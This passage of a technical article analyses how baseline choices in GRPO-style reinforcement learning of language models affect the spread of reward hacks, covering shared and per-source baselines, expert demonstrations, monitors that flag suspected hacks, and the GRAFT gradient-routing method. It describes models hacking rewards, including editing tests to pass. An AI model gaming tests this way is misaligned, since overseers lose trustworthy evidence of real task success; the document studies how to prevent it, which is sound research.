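| Importance weights | Baseline | Change in hacks | Change in honest successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.07 | +0.33 |
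| None | 0.3, the source's mean | +0.04 | +0.22 |
| None | 0.65, raised by hacks from another source | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Full | Any constant | +0.12 | −0.01 |

With a baseline of 0.65, the update pushes the permissive-prompt policy away from the well-behaved rollouts, and hacks grow faster than honest successes. If the baseline is zero instead, the model imitates every rollout that passed, and hacks become less likely because nearly all of those rollouts are honest. A separate baseline for each source, set at or below that source's mean reward, is therefore safer than one that includes hacks from other sources.

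Full importance weights would defeat the purpose of the method because they recover the update that rollouts from the permissive prompt would have given, which favours hacking.

The training code has to handle this ratio deliberately. In *MIGRATE*, Phan, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to search for solutions to a single problem, such as a molecule with certain properties. Each group combined fresh attempts, the best earlier attempts, and variations that the model wrote under a different prompt. They subtracted one mean reward for the whole group and trained on all the samples under the original task prompt. In their formula, the token ratio also uses the task prompt for both the old and the new policy, so it corrects for changes in the weights since sampling but not for the change of prompt.

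MIGRATE found better solutions than methods without these mixed groups on word search, molecule design and grid puzzles. In a search, the model is supposed to imitate whatever scores highest. But the same combination of a shared mean and a changed prompt would teach a model to hack if the variation prompt led to hacks.

### Expert demonstrations

If each source of rollouts has its own baseline, a lone expert demonstration contributes nothing to training, because the baseline equals its own reward and its advantage is zero. The same happens when there are several demonstrations and all of them earn a reward of 1. Methods that learn from expert demonstrations therefore compare the demonstrations' rewards with those of the model's own attempts.

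LUFFY, a widely used form of mixed-policy GRPO, puts complete expert solutions in the group and subtracts one mean from all the rewards. The expert's token probabilities are usually unavailable, so the algorithm sets them to 1, as Zhong and colleagues describe. Each expert token's weight is then its probability under the current policy, so a token with probability 0.02 gets far less weight than one with probability 0.9. LUFFY reshapes the weights to counter this imbalance.

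Setting the probability to 1 does not make the baseline harmless. For an answer of one token, and without the reshaping, its average contribution is

$$-b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \mu(y)\, \pi_\theta(y),$$

which reduces the overlap between the policy and the expert. It cancels only if the expert is equally likely to choose every token.

*Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes MENTOR, a method in which a stronger model influences the choice of token mainly where the trained model is uncertain. MENTOR leaves these guided rollouts out of the group mean, so the model's unguided rollouts are scored only against each other. A guided rollout's advantage is its reward minus the unguided mean, or zero if the difference is negative, multiplied by a coefficient that falls from 1 to 0 during training.

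Suppose one of four unguided rollouts passes and all four guided ones do. The unguided mean is 0.25 and the shared mean is 0.625. Before any scaling, the two designs give the following advantages:

| Rollout | Shared mean | Unguided mean |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided success | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| Unguided failure | −0.625 | −0.25 |
| Guided success | +0.375 | +0.75 |

Under the shared mean, good guided rollouts lower the advantages of the model's own attempts, much as hacks do. Using the unguided mean avoids this and makes the model imitate the guide more strongly. That helps when the guide is trustworthy, but if the guided rollouts were hacks, it would double their advantage, as it does for the prompted hacks above.

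Jiang and colleagues compared MENTOR with LUFFY and with GRPO on the model's own rollouts. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | LUFFY | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.0 | 31.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.8 | 42.8 | 46.7 |

MENTOR did best on all three models, but the baseline may not be the reason, since the methods also generate their expert rollouts differently. A shared mean can still give good results. Zhong and colleagues kept it and beat LUFFY with a method that gradually shortens the expert text the model starts from and replaces failed completions with the expert's full solution. Their method also gives expert tokens full weight once the model's probability for them reaches 0.1.

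If the model already hacks a task, either baseline can fail to reinforce the expert demonstration. An expert solution that earns no more than the hacks gets no positive advantage, just like a lone honest success among hacks. If it earns only partial credit, its advantage can be negative. For example, an expert solution that earns 0.6 beside seven hacks that earn 1 gets an advantage of −0.35 under the shared mean, so the algorithm trains the model away from the demonstration. MENTOR's floor would raise this advantage to zero but could not make it positive.

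### Lowering the baseline for old rollouts

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when an algorithm trains for a long time on rollouts from a fixed source. Their method, AsymRE, uses no importance weights and subtracts an adjustable baseline $V$. They prove that if $V$ is below the source's mean reward $V^\mu$, a softmax policy with a separate logit for each output converges to

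$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mu(y)\,(r(y) - V) - \tau\big)}{V^\mu - V},$$

where the number $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the source. Once $V$ reaches the source's mean, this guarantee no longer holds and the policy usually collapses onto a single output.

Applied to the late state of the three-outcome policy, with 80% hacks, 10% honest successes and 10% failures, the formula gives:

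- At a baseline of 0, the policy ends with 89% hacks and 11% honest successes.
- At 0.5, the mean of the honest rollouts, it ends with 94% hacks and 6% honest successes.
- From about 0.67 upwards, honest successes disappear. The mean of all the rollouts is 0.9.

In this off-policy setting, letting hacks raise the baseline eliminates honest successes, even though both receive the same reward. Lowering the baseline only reduces this loss. With a baseline of zero, the policy imitates every attempt that passed, so it keeps the source's ratio of eight hacks to one honest success.

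Arnal and colleagues also considered repeated rounds, in which the final policy of each round generates the rollouts for the next. The policy reaches the highest possible reward only if the baseline is low enough, though a very low baseline slows learning. They tested the method on simple choice problems and on language models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, and concluded that a low baseline is the right choice for off-policy training.

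*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a later, less one-sided comparison. In one off-policy setting, AsymRE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4. AsymRE did better on four of the benchmarks, including MATH500 (79.2 against 70.2), and worse on the other three, which were sets of competition problems. GRPO also uses clipped ratios, so the baseline was not the only difference between the methods.

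Cao and colleagues interpret the lower baseline as a form of caution. It keeps the policy close to the rollouts it has data on, where it is less likely to overestimate rewards. This protects the model if the source rollouts are honest attempts with accurate rewards, but if they contain many hacks, it keeps the model close to those hacks.

They also show how a KL penalty can make the source's mean a suitable baseline. The penalty has to be part of the reward, so that a rollout loses reward as the policy makes it more likely relative to a reference model. At the optimal policy, every rollout then has the same penalised reward and zero advantage, so a shared mean and separate means give the same result. But this policy is still optimal for the faulty reward, so hacks and honest successes that earn the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

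### Weighting successes and failures differently

Le Roux and colleagues proposed Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which weights rollouts differently depending on whether their reward is above or below the baseline. Rollouts above the baseline get a weight of 1, so the model can learn quickly from good answers it rarely produces. Rollouts below it get their importance weight, capped at 1, so the update pushes against them less as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

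"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" (TOPR) compared several methods by training Llama 3 8B for one pass over 16 saved answers per problem, with rewards of +1 and −1. REINFORCE without importance weights improved at first and then collapsed. PPO made little progress because clipping soon removed most of the data. DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did better, and TOPR did best of these four. A variant that capped the importance weights at 1 for both positive and negative answers peaked slightly higher than TOPR but performed poorly when few answers were correct.

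They also varied the baseline $c$, which changes how much the correct answers count. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, their effective share is

$$\tilde p = \frac{p\,(1-c)}{1 + (1-2p)\,c}.$$

Using the mean reward as the baseline always makes $\tilde p$ equal to 50%. Accuracy was highest when $\tilde p$ was about 10% to 20%. If half the answers in a dataset are correct, that range corresponds to a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, above the mean reward of 0.

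AsymRE needs a baseline below the mean reward, while TOPR worked best with one above it. TOPR can emphasise failures because its weights make their influence fade, whereas AsymRE keeps pushing the policy away from them. Advice about baselines therefore does not carry over from one weighting scheme to another.

TOPR depends on its positive examples being good. It would give a prompted hack with a positive advantage a weight of 1, even if the model hacks only 2% of the time under the ordinary prompt. The hack's full importance weight could be as low as 0.02, so TOPR would reinforce it up to fifty times as strongly as full importance weighting would.

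### Groups with old checkpoints

If one old checkpoint generated the whole group, the ordinary group mean is already that checkpoint's own baseline. In *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2025) updated the model that generates rollouts only once every several steps. They computed the mean and standard deviation from the older policy's rollouts and used importance ratios. Their guarantee of improvement requires the old and current policies to be close. In their experiments, this off-policy training matched or clearly outperformed on-policy GRPO.

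Mixing checkpoints in one group is riskier when hacking is spreading during a run. Suppose half the rollouts come from an earlier, mostly honest checkpoint and average a reward of 0.4, while half come from the current policy and average 0.9 because it hacks. The shared mean of 0.65 gives the earlier checkpoint's rollouts an average advantage of −0.25. Without importance weights, this pushes the policy away from its earlier, more honest behaviour. Computing a separate mean for each checkpoint removes that push.

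Advantages that sum to zero may still not balance in the update. In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied training on old rollouts without saved probabilities from the policy that generated them. Their loss multiplies each advantage by the rollout's average negative log-probability per token, which is large for text that is unlikely under the current policy. A success with an advantage of +0.5 and an average of 0.2 contributes 0.1 to the loss, while a failure with an advantage of −0.5 and an average of 2 contributes −1, which is ten times as large in magnitude. They found that old failures can dominate and destabilise training in this way.

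The proposed remedy divides each rollout's loss by its own average negative log-probability, which restores the balance between positive and negative contributions. It does not correct the advantages, so it cannot undo the effect of hacks on a shared mean.

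## Setting separate baselines for hacking and honest behaviour

A rollout's source is known before sampling, but whether it is a hack depends on what the model writes. If hacks and honest attempts have separate baselines, the baseline subtracted from a rollout's reward therefore depends on the rollout itself, which breaks Williams's condition. This does more than rescale the expected gradient, which is the only effect of including a rollout's own reward in the group mean.

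In the earlier group of six hacks, one honest success and one honest failure, separate baselines give the honest rollouts advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, the same as they would get without any hacks in the group. Each hack gets an advantage of zero, so the update no longer reinforces hacking.

### The case for comparing like with like

The most developed argument for separate baselines comes from work on search agents, language models that answer questions using a search engine. In *Stratified GRPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the rollouts for each question into strata by the number of searches the model made. They argue that using a single group mean as the baseline leads to an "apples-to-oranges" comparison between different search strategies.

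Suppose four rollouts search once and three of them answer correctly, while four search several times and only one answers correctly. The group's mean reward is 0.5, so the rollouts with several searches have an average advantage of −0.25. Training therefore discourages searching several times, although this may be the only way to answer harder questions once the model has learned to do it well. If the baseline for those four rollouts is their own mean of 0.25, the correct one gets an advantage of +0.75 instead of +0.5, and each wrong one gets −0.25 instead of −0.5.

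In general, the usual advantage of a rollout in stratum $k$ splits into two pieces:

$$r_i - \bar r = (r_i - \bar r_k) + (\bar r_k - \bar r).$$

The difference $r_i - \bar r_k$ compares the rollout with others of its kind. The offset $\bar r_k - \bar r$ is the same for every rollout in the stratum, and Zhu and colleagues call it **cross-stratum bias**. In the group with six hacks, this offset is +0.125 for the hacks and −0.375 for the two honest attempts.

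They also prove that removing the offset never increases the variance of the advantages. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $n_k$ in stratum $k$, the variance falls by

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_k n_k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r)^2,$$

which is zero only if every stratum has the same mean. In the group with six hacks, the variance falls from 0.109 to 0.063.

Their full method also divides each stratum's advantages by that stratum's standard deviation, then blends the result with the ordinary GRPO advantage. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-3B with eight rollouts per question and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the average scores.

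| Model | GRPO | Separate strata | Separate strata blended with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.3 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| Instruct | 29.2 | 39.9 | 40.5 |

*Stratified GRPO* reports gains of up to 11.3 points over GRPO, and a later conference version, which adds deep-research benchmarks, reports up to 12.6. The 11.3-point gain is for the instruct model and comes partly from avoiding a collapse that occurred when that model was trained with GRPO. The base model's gains over GRPO were almost entirely on questions that require several facts, and its scores on the three benchmarks of simpler questions stayed within a point of GRPO's. It also learned to make about 2.5 searches per question, compared with around one for the base model trained with GRPO.

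### What separate baselines remove from the gradient

Let $P_k$ be the probability that the policy produces a rollout in stratum $k$, and let $m_k$ be the expected reward of such a rollout. The expected reward is $J = \sum_k P_k m_k$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\sum_k P_k\, \nabla_\theta m_k}_{\text{within strata}} + \underbrace{\sum_k m_k\, \nabla_\theta P_k}_{\text{between strata}}.$$

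The within-stratum part makes the model better at each kind of behaviour, for example by making honest attempts succeed more often. The between-stratum part makes the model more often choose the kinds of behaviour that get more reward.

Separate baselines delete the between-stratum part. The reason is that the log-probability gradient, averaged over the rollouts in a fixed stratum, equals $\nabla_\theta \log P_k$. Subtracting $m_k$ from every reward in stratum $k$ therefore adds, on average,

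$$-\sum_k P_k\, m_k\, \nabla_\theta \log P_k = -\sum_k m_k\, \nabla_\theta P_k,$$

which exactly cancels the between-stratum part. A baseline shared by all strata would add nothing on average.

Zhu and colleagues derive the corresponding result for their own estimator, before blending, in their Theorem 3. With $\sigma_k$ as the standard deviation of rewards in stratum $k$ and $\varepsilon$ as a small constant that prevents division by zero, the average update is

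$$\sum_k \frac{P_k}{\sigma_k + \varepsilon}\, \nabla_\theta m_k.$$

This contains only within-stratum improvement, reweighted by the standard deviations. The proof splits the gradient of a rollout's log-probability into two parts, one for landing in the stratum and one for producing that rollout once there. The first part is multiplied by the stratum's average advantage, which is zero, so in the paper's words, "the structural part of the gradient is eliminated."

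Separate baselines remove an offset that Zhu and colleagues call bias. Whether that name is right depends on what the update is meant to estimate, since an estimator is biased if its average differs from its target. If the target is the gradient of expected reward, subtracting the group mean gives an unbiased update apart from a constant factor. Subtracting separate means gives a biased one, because it removes the offset, which carries the between-stratum part of the true gradient.

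They use the word differently, to mean that the advantages within a stratum don't average to zero. They also prove that their estimator is "globally unbiased", but this means only that its advantages average to zero over all rollouts, not that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward.

This problem was known before language models were trained this way. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) points out that a baseline that depends on the chosen action can add bias. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the term that corrects it. When each stratum has its own baseline, that term is $\sum_k m_k \nabla_\theta P_k$, which is the part of the gradient that the separate baselines removed. Estimating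 it from the same rollouts means adding $\bar r_k - \bar r$ back to each advantage, which restores the ordinary group mean as the baseline.

A biased update can still train a better model. Tucker and colleagues examined the code for several methods with action-dependent baselines and found that it didn't match the unbiased formulas in the papers. The differences introduced bias but reduced variance, and the methods' success depended on them.

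Search agents may benefit from bias for a different reason. Early in training, rollouts with several searches earn little reward because the model is bad at using them, so the between-stratum part of the advantage discourages repeated searching before the model can improve at it. Removing that part gives the model time to learn to search repeatedly in a useful way.

But the between-stratum part may also have helped in these experiments. Separate strata create no direct reward pressure to search more often, and blending in the GRPO advantage restores some. For the base model, the blend gave GRPO a weight of 40% and scored 4.9 points higher than separate strata alone. Zhu and colleagues introduced blending because small strata have noisy means, and their experiments do not show how much of the gain came from reducing that noise and how much from restoring pressure to search.

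Their variance theorem is also limited, because it covers the advantages and not the updates. In the early state of the three-outcome policy, with 30% hacks, 10% honest successes and 60% failures, separate baselines reduce the variance of the advantages from 0.24 to 0.086 but raise the variance of a one-rollout update from 0.070 to 0.081. The update variance rises because honest successes are rare, so their log-probability gradients are large, and separate baselines raise their advantage from +0.6 to +0.86. In the late state, with 80% hacks and 10% each of honest successes and failures, separate baselines reduce the update variance from 0.106 to 0.068.

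### Hacks without reward pressure, and penalties without effect

When hacks earn more on average than honest attempts, the between-stratum part moves the policy from honest work to hacking. In the late state with a shared baseline, the log-probability of hacks rises at a rate of 0.024 and that of honest successes falls at 0.046. With separate baselines, the log-probability of hacks stops rising and that of honest successes rises at 0.05. Separate baselines therefore change the average direction of training, which a single shared baseline cannot do.

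Even with separate baselines, hacks can spread for reasons unrelated to their own reward. In the early state, their log-probability rises at a rate of 0.043 because the update makes failures less likely and the softmax function passes some of the freed probability to hacks. In a model with shared weights, the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe can also make hacks more likely.

If a developer penalises every hack equally, separate baselines cancel the penalty. Suppose a detector catches all six hacks in the group above and gives each a reward of −1. The mean reward for hacks is then also −1, so each hack has an advantage of zero.

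| Rollout | Group mean, hacks earn 1 | Group mean, hacks earn −1 | Separate means, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hack | +0.125 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Honest success | +0.125 | +1.625 | +0.5 |
| Honest failure | −0.875 | +0.625 | −0.5 |

With the group mean, the penalty gives even the honest failure a positive advantage, so the model learns that an honest attempt is better than a hack whether or not the attempt succeeds. With separate means, the penalty has no effect, and this would be true even if it were −100.

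*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that adding the same constant to every reward in a normalised group leaves every advantage unchanged. Separate baselines put the hacks in their own group, so a uniform penalty for hacking doesn't change their advantages. Zhu and colleagues present this property as a strength of their method because it makes training insensitive to arbitrary shifts in reward. That may be harmless for search counts, but a penalty for hacking is a deliberate shift, meant to affect training.

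Penalties of different sizes only teach the model which hacks to prefer. If three hacks receive −1 and three milder ones receive −0.5, their mean is −0.75 and each mild hack gets an advantage of +0.25. Similarly, if some hacks score higher than others, the within-stratum part trains the model towards the higher-scoring hacks. Dividing by the stratum's standard deviation makes this worse when the rewards are close together. With five hacks scoring 1 and one scoring 0.99, the five get advantages of +0.45 each and the other gets −2.24.

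Separate baselines require a label for every rollout. A developer with reliable labels could use them better by giving hacks the reward of a failure and keeping one baseline for the whole group. In the late state, honest successes would then rise at a rate of 0.146, compared with 0.05 under separate baselines, and hacks would become less likely at a rate of 0.024 instead of holding steady.

### Keeping part of the pressure between strata

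A training algorithm can also keep some of the between-stratum part, or strengthen it. *One Offset, Two Directions*, by Zhou, Liu and Chen, does this with a single number $\lambda$:

$$b_i = \bar r + \lambda\,(\bar r_k - \bar r).$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the baseline is the group mean, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the subgroup's own mean. Zhou, Liu and Chen call positive values of $\lambda$ Alignment, because they move the baseline towards the subgroup's mean. Negative values, which they call Contrast, move it away and so enlarge the differences between subgroups.

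For strata defined by behaviour, and without division by the standard deviation, the derivation above gives an average update of

$$\sum_k P_k\, \nabla_\theta m_k + (1-\lambda)\sum_k m_k\, \nabla_\theta P_k,$$

apart from small corrections for finite groups. A $\lambda$ of 0.3 keeps 70% of the between-stratum part, while −0.3 raises it to 130%.

Zhou, Liu and Chen tested the method on mathematics problems. For each problem, the model wrote several possible strategies, and the training code selected four and sampled eight rollouts per strategy. The table shows their results, averaged over four sets of competition problems. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of single attempts, and pass@16 is the share of problems solved by at least one of 16 attempts.

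| Training method | Qwen3-8B pass@1 | Qwen3-8B pass@16 | Olmo3-7B pass@1 | Olmo3-7B pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, no strategies | 23.5 | 52.0 | 31.2 | 57.5 |
| Strategies, $\lambda = 0$ | 22.3 | 50.0 | 29.0 | 55.3 |
| Strategies, $\lambda = +0.3$ | 22.9 | 51.2 | 28.8 | 56.7 |
| Strategies, $\lambda = -0.3$ | 23.3 | 53.7 | 29.2 | 57.9 |

Among the runs that used strategies, both signs improved pass@16, and the negative sign improved it more. But plain GRPO had the best pass@1 on both models, and its pass@16 was less than two points behind Contrast on Qwen and less than half a point behind on Olmo. Adding strategies to the training prompts lowered the scores, which Zhou, Liu and Chen attribute to the test prompts having none. The baseline adjustment mostly made up for that loss.

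Larger adjustments did not help. On Qwen, pass@16 fell to 47.0 at $\lambda = -0.7$, below the 50.0 without adjustment. Assigning each subgroup's offset to a different subgroup lowered pass@16 to about 48 for both signs, so the gains depended on matching each offset to the right subgroup.

These experiments provide little evidence about strata defined by behaviour. Each strategy was part of the prompt before the rollout began, and the model trained under that same prompt. A constant baseline for each prompt therefore doesn't change the average update, so $\lambda$ should have had little effect on the average direction of training. The differences in score would have to come from noise in the updates, or from details of the algorithm such as clipping and division by the standard deviation.

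*Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a closer parallel, a method called CANON. CANON sorts 16 responses to the same prompt by a property such as length or entropy (how uncertain the model was while writing) and splits them into two halves. It then compares each response's reward with the mean reward of its own half, the mean of the other half, or a mixture of the two.

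If the other half's mean has weight $w$ in this mixture, the baseline is the same as in *One Offset, Two Directions* with $\lambda = 1 - 2w$. CANON therefore already covered values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 1, although *One Offset, Two Directions* states that no earlier method covered negative values. The table gives average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B when the responses were split by entropy.

| Baseline | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three hard logic benchmarks |
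|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the other half | −1 | 57.6 | 25.7 |
| Mean of all responses | 0 | 55.7 | 26.2 |
| Mean of the response's own half | +1 | 54.7 | 29.1 |

Which sign worked better depended on the task. Splitting the responses at random and comparing each with the other half gave 55.7 on mathematics, the same as using the ordinary mean, so the property used for the split mattered.

The model's entropy fell as the baseline gave more weight to the other half's mean, and rose as it gave more weight to the mean of the response's own half. Chen and colleagues report a significant decline in training reward when they used only the own-half mean. This fits the derivation, because an update without the between-stratum part no longer follows the full gradient of reward.

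Neither group of researchers tested hacks, so the effect of $\lambda$ on hacking is an inference from the formula. The next table applies the formula to the late state of the three-outcome policy, with hacks and honest attempts as the two strata. The entries are rates of change in log-probability.

| $\lambda$ | Hacks, if they earn 1 | Honest successes, if hacks earn 1 | Hacks, if they earn −1 | Honest successes, if hacks earn −1 |
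|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | +0.031 | −0.075 | −0.094 | +0.424 |
| 0 | +0.024 | −0.046 | −0.072 | +0.338 |
| +0.3 | +0.017 | −0.017 | −0.050 | +0.252 |
| +1 | 0 | +0.050 | 0 | +0.050 |

A positive $\lambda$ would slow the shift towards unpunished hacks, but it would also weaken a penalty. In this example, $\lambda$ would have to exceed about 0.48 before honest successes started to grow. A negative $\lambda$ would strengthen a penalty, but would speed up hacking if the reward still favoured hacks. The right sign therefore depends on whether hacks earn more or less on average than honest attempts, which can vary between prompts and during a run.

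The better results for negative $\lambda$ on mathematics are a poor guide to cases where the model reward hacks. Zhou, Liu and Chen tentatively attribute them to the reward being a fairly reliable indicator of a strategy's quality. When hacks earn full marks, a high average reward no longer indicates a good strategy, and Contrast would reinforce the hacking.

### When a stratum has few rollouts

If a group contains only one honest attempt, the mean of its stratum equals its own reward, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it, even if it succeeded. When 10% of rollouts are honest, 81% of groups of eight contain at most one honest attempt. With separate baselines, honest attempts provide no training signal in those groups.

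Strata with two or three rollouts lose part of their signal. Including a rollout's own reward in the mean of $n$ rollouts multiplies the advantages by $(n-1)/n$, which is only ½ for a stratum of two. Averaged over all groups of size $G$, and without division by the standard deviation, the weight on a stratum's improvement falls from $P_k$ to

$$P_k - \frac{1 - (1-P_k)^G}{G}.$$

In groups of eight, honest attempts keep 48% of their full weight when they make up 20% of rollouts, 29% when they make up 10%, and only about 3% when they make up 1%. Separate baselines therefore slow learning from honest attempts most when those attempts are rarest. Larger groups reduce this shrinkage, and in groups of 64, honest attempts that make up 10% of rollouts keep 84% of their weight. A leave-one-out mean within the stratum would correct the shrinkage when the stratum contains two or more rollouts, but a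 single rollout would still have no others to be compared with.

The mean of a small stratum is also noisy. With pass-or-fail rewards, its standard error can be as high as 0.18 for eight rollouts and 0.35 for two. Dividing by the stratum's standard deviation adds distortion, because two rollouts with different rewards always get advantages of +1 and −1.

Blending with the group mean is how Zhu and colleagues deal with small strata:

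$$A_i = \alpha A_i^{\text{stratum}} + (1-\alpha) A_i^{\text{group}}.$$

They used $\alpha = 0.8$ for the instruct model and 0.6 for the base model. Blending also restores part of a penalty on hacks. In the group with six hacks, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and division by the standard deviation, each hack's advantage is +0.08 if hacks earn 1 and −0.11 if they earn −1, compared with +0.38 and −0.54 under ordinary GRPO.

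Another option is to use wider strata when narrow ones are too small. *EG-GRPO* (2026) trains search agents by comparing individual steps taken from the same state of knowledge, and uses wider comparisons when exact matches are scarce. Its average score across five benchmarks was 32.3, compared with 31.6 for comparing steps across the whole prompt and 30.1 for using only exact matches.

A baseline can also give more weight to a stratum's own mean as the stratum grows. *EBPO* (2026) does something similar for whole groups, blending each group's noisy mean with a more stable average from the training history. In a stratum of $n$ responses, the stratum's mean could get a weight of $n/(n+2)$ and the group mean the rest.

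When hacks are common, it matters what the honest baseline is blended with. Suppose one honest program scores 0.6 and seven hacks each score 1. The group mean is 0.95, so the blended baseline is 0.83 and the honest program gets an advantage of −0.23. Blending with the group mean thus allows hacks to raise the honest baseline, especially when there are few honest attempts. Blending with a running average of earlier honest rewards would avoid this. If that average were 0.4, the baseline would be 0.47 and the honest program would get an advantage of +0.13.

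## Keeping suspected hacks out of the baseline

Using separate baselines for hacks and honest attempts requires a label on every rollout, but developers are more likely to have a monitor that flags some rollouts as suspected hacks. The monitor might search for keywords, compare files before and after an attempt, or use a language model as a judge. Developers must then decide separately whether a flagged rollout's reward counts towards the baseline and whether the rollout changes the model's weights.

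*Test-time Reinforcement Learning for Anomalous Video Understanding* (2026) adds a rollout to the baseline instead of removing one. GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of 0 when all the rewards in a group are equal, so this method includes an imaginary rollout with a reward of 0 when it computes the mean and standard deviation. The imaginary rollout has no text and is not used in the update. In a group of eight hacks that all earn 1, adding this rollout would give each hack an advantage of +0.35.

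### Four ways to treat a flagged rollout

The earlier group has six hacks and one honest success, which each earn 1, and one honest failure, which earns 0. Suppose a monitor flags all six hacks. The training code can then leave them out of the mean, leave them out of the update, do both, or lower their reward, in this example to 0.

The last two columns of the table give average rates of change in log-probability for the late state of the three-outcome policy, where 80% of rollouts are hacks, 10% are honest successes and 10% are failures.

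| Treatment of flagged hacks | Each hack | Honest success | Honest failure | Change in hacks | Change in honest successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.024 | −0.046 |
| Out of the mean only | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.024 | −0.046 |
| Out of the update only | no update | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.019 | −0.027 |
| Out of both | no update | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.050 |
| Reward lowered to 0 | −0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.024 | +0.146 |

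Leaving the hacks out of the mean raises the advantage of the honest success and of each hack to +0.5. The average update stays the same if the mean for each honest rollout also leaves out that rollout's own reward. Otherwise, hacks replace honest successes faster. With two unflagged rollouts, including each one's own reward in its mean halves the honest advantages, while the hacks' advantages stay at +0.5.

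Leaving the hacks out of the update but not the mean has a less obvious flaw. A baseline $b$ has no average effect only when every rollout enters the update. If the flagged rollouts drop out, its average contribution is

$$-b \sum_{y\ \text{unflagged}} \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -b\, \nabla_\theta P(\text{unflagged}) = b\, \nabla_\theta P(\text{flagged}).$$

A positive baseline therefore makes flagged behaviour more likely, even though the model never trains on an example of it. In the group above, the two honest advantages sum to −0.75, so the update makes whatever the honest attempts have in common less likely. In the late state, hacks become more common almost as fast as they would without the monitor. Here, hacks in the baseline harm honest behaviour on average, which they cannot do when an on-policy update includes the whole group.

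When all hacks earn the same reward, leaving them out of both the mean and the update has the same effect as using separate baselines. Only lowering the reward for hacks actively discourages them.

There is a similar choice with responses cut off by a length limit. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), penalising them adds noise to the reward, while masking them helps only when the limit is short.

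### GRAFT: sending flagged rollouts to removable parameters

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that lets the model learn from flagged hacks, but only in parameters that are deleted after training. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons, the RETAIN and FORGET adapters, to each layer. Both are active while the model attempts the task. An unflagged rollout updates both adapters, and a flagged one updates only FORGET, with double weight. After training, developers delete the FORGET adapter and deploy the rest.

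The model also trains on an "anchor" environment without loopholes, using only the RETAIN adapter because that is how it will be deployed. The monitor never changes rewards in the target environment, because penalising or filtering flagged hacks can favour hacks that the monitor misses. The double weight is meant to avoid the same problem, since a weaker update on flagged rollouts would act like a penalty.

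GRAFT computes the baseline from the unflagged rollouts in the group and subtracts it from every reward. The standard deviation still includes all rollouts:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\text{unflagged rewards})}{\operatorname{std}(\text{all rewards})}.$$

In the group of eight above, the honest success gets +1.51 and the honest failure gets −1.51. Each hack also gets +1.51, but this affects only the FORGET adapter. With the ordinary group mean, the two honest advantages would be +0.38 and −2.65, for a total of −2.27 across the rollouts that train the RETAIN adapter. Ward and colleagues call such negative totals "undesirable for stable performance" once the FORGET adapter is removed.

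They argue that the new baseline leaves the learned policy the same on average, because policy gradients do not depend on the baseline. They add that this is only approximate, since an unflagged rollout's own reward enters its baseline. But the argument also needs every rollout to have equal weight in the update. In GRAFT, a flagged rollout has a weight of 0 in the RETAIN adapter and 2 in the FORGET adapter. Before the division by the standard deviation, lowering the baseline by $\delta$ therefore adds, on average,

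$$-\delta\, \nabla_{\theta_R} P(\text{flagged}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad +\delta\, \nabla_{\theta_F} P(\text{flagged})$$

to the updates of RETAIN and FORGET. The lower baseline trains RETAIN away from flagged behaviour and FORGET towards it. These effects may offset each other while both adapters are active, but the deployed model contains only RETAIN. The baseline may therefore matter more to GRAFT than its authors suggest.

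If the monitor leaves only one rollout in a group unflagged, that rollout still gets zero advantage, as it would in a stratum of one. If the monitor flags the whole group, GRAFT uses the ordinary group mean as the baseline.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with 16 rollouts per prompt in Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment where a model can edit the test. The monitor caught every hack of one kind and no hacks of any other kind. The table gives averages over eight seeds for GRAFT and three for each variant.

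| Model | Task performance | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 4.7% |
| GRAFT | 79.2% | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without the anchor environment | 77.8% | 0.4% |
| GRAFT without routing | similar to GRAFT | about 22% |

The table implies a gain of 19 percentage points over the starting model, though the paper's text reports roughly 16 in a hack-free version of the task. Before the FORGET adapter was deleted, the GRAFT model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of rollouts. Without intervention, the model hacked in most rollouts, and two of three runs collapsed. When only half of the prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

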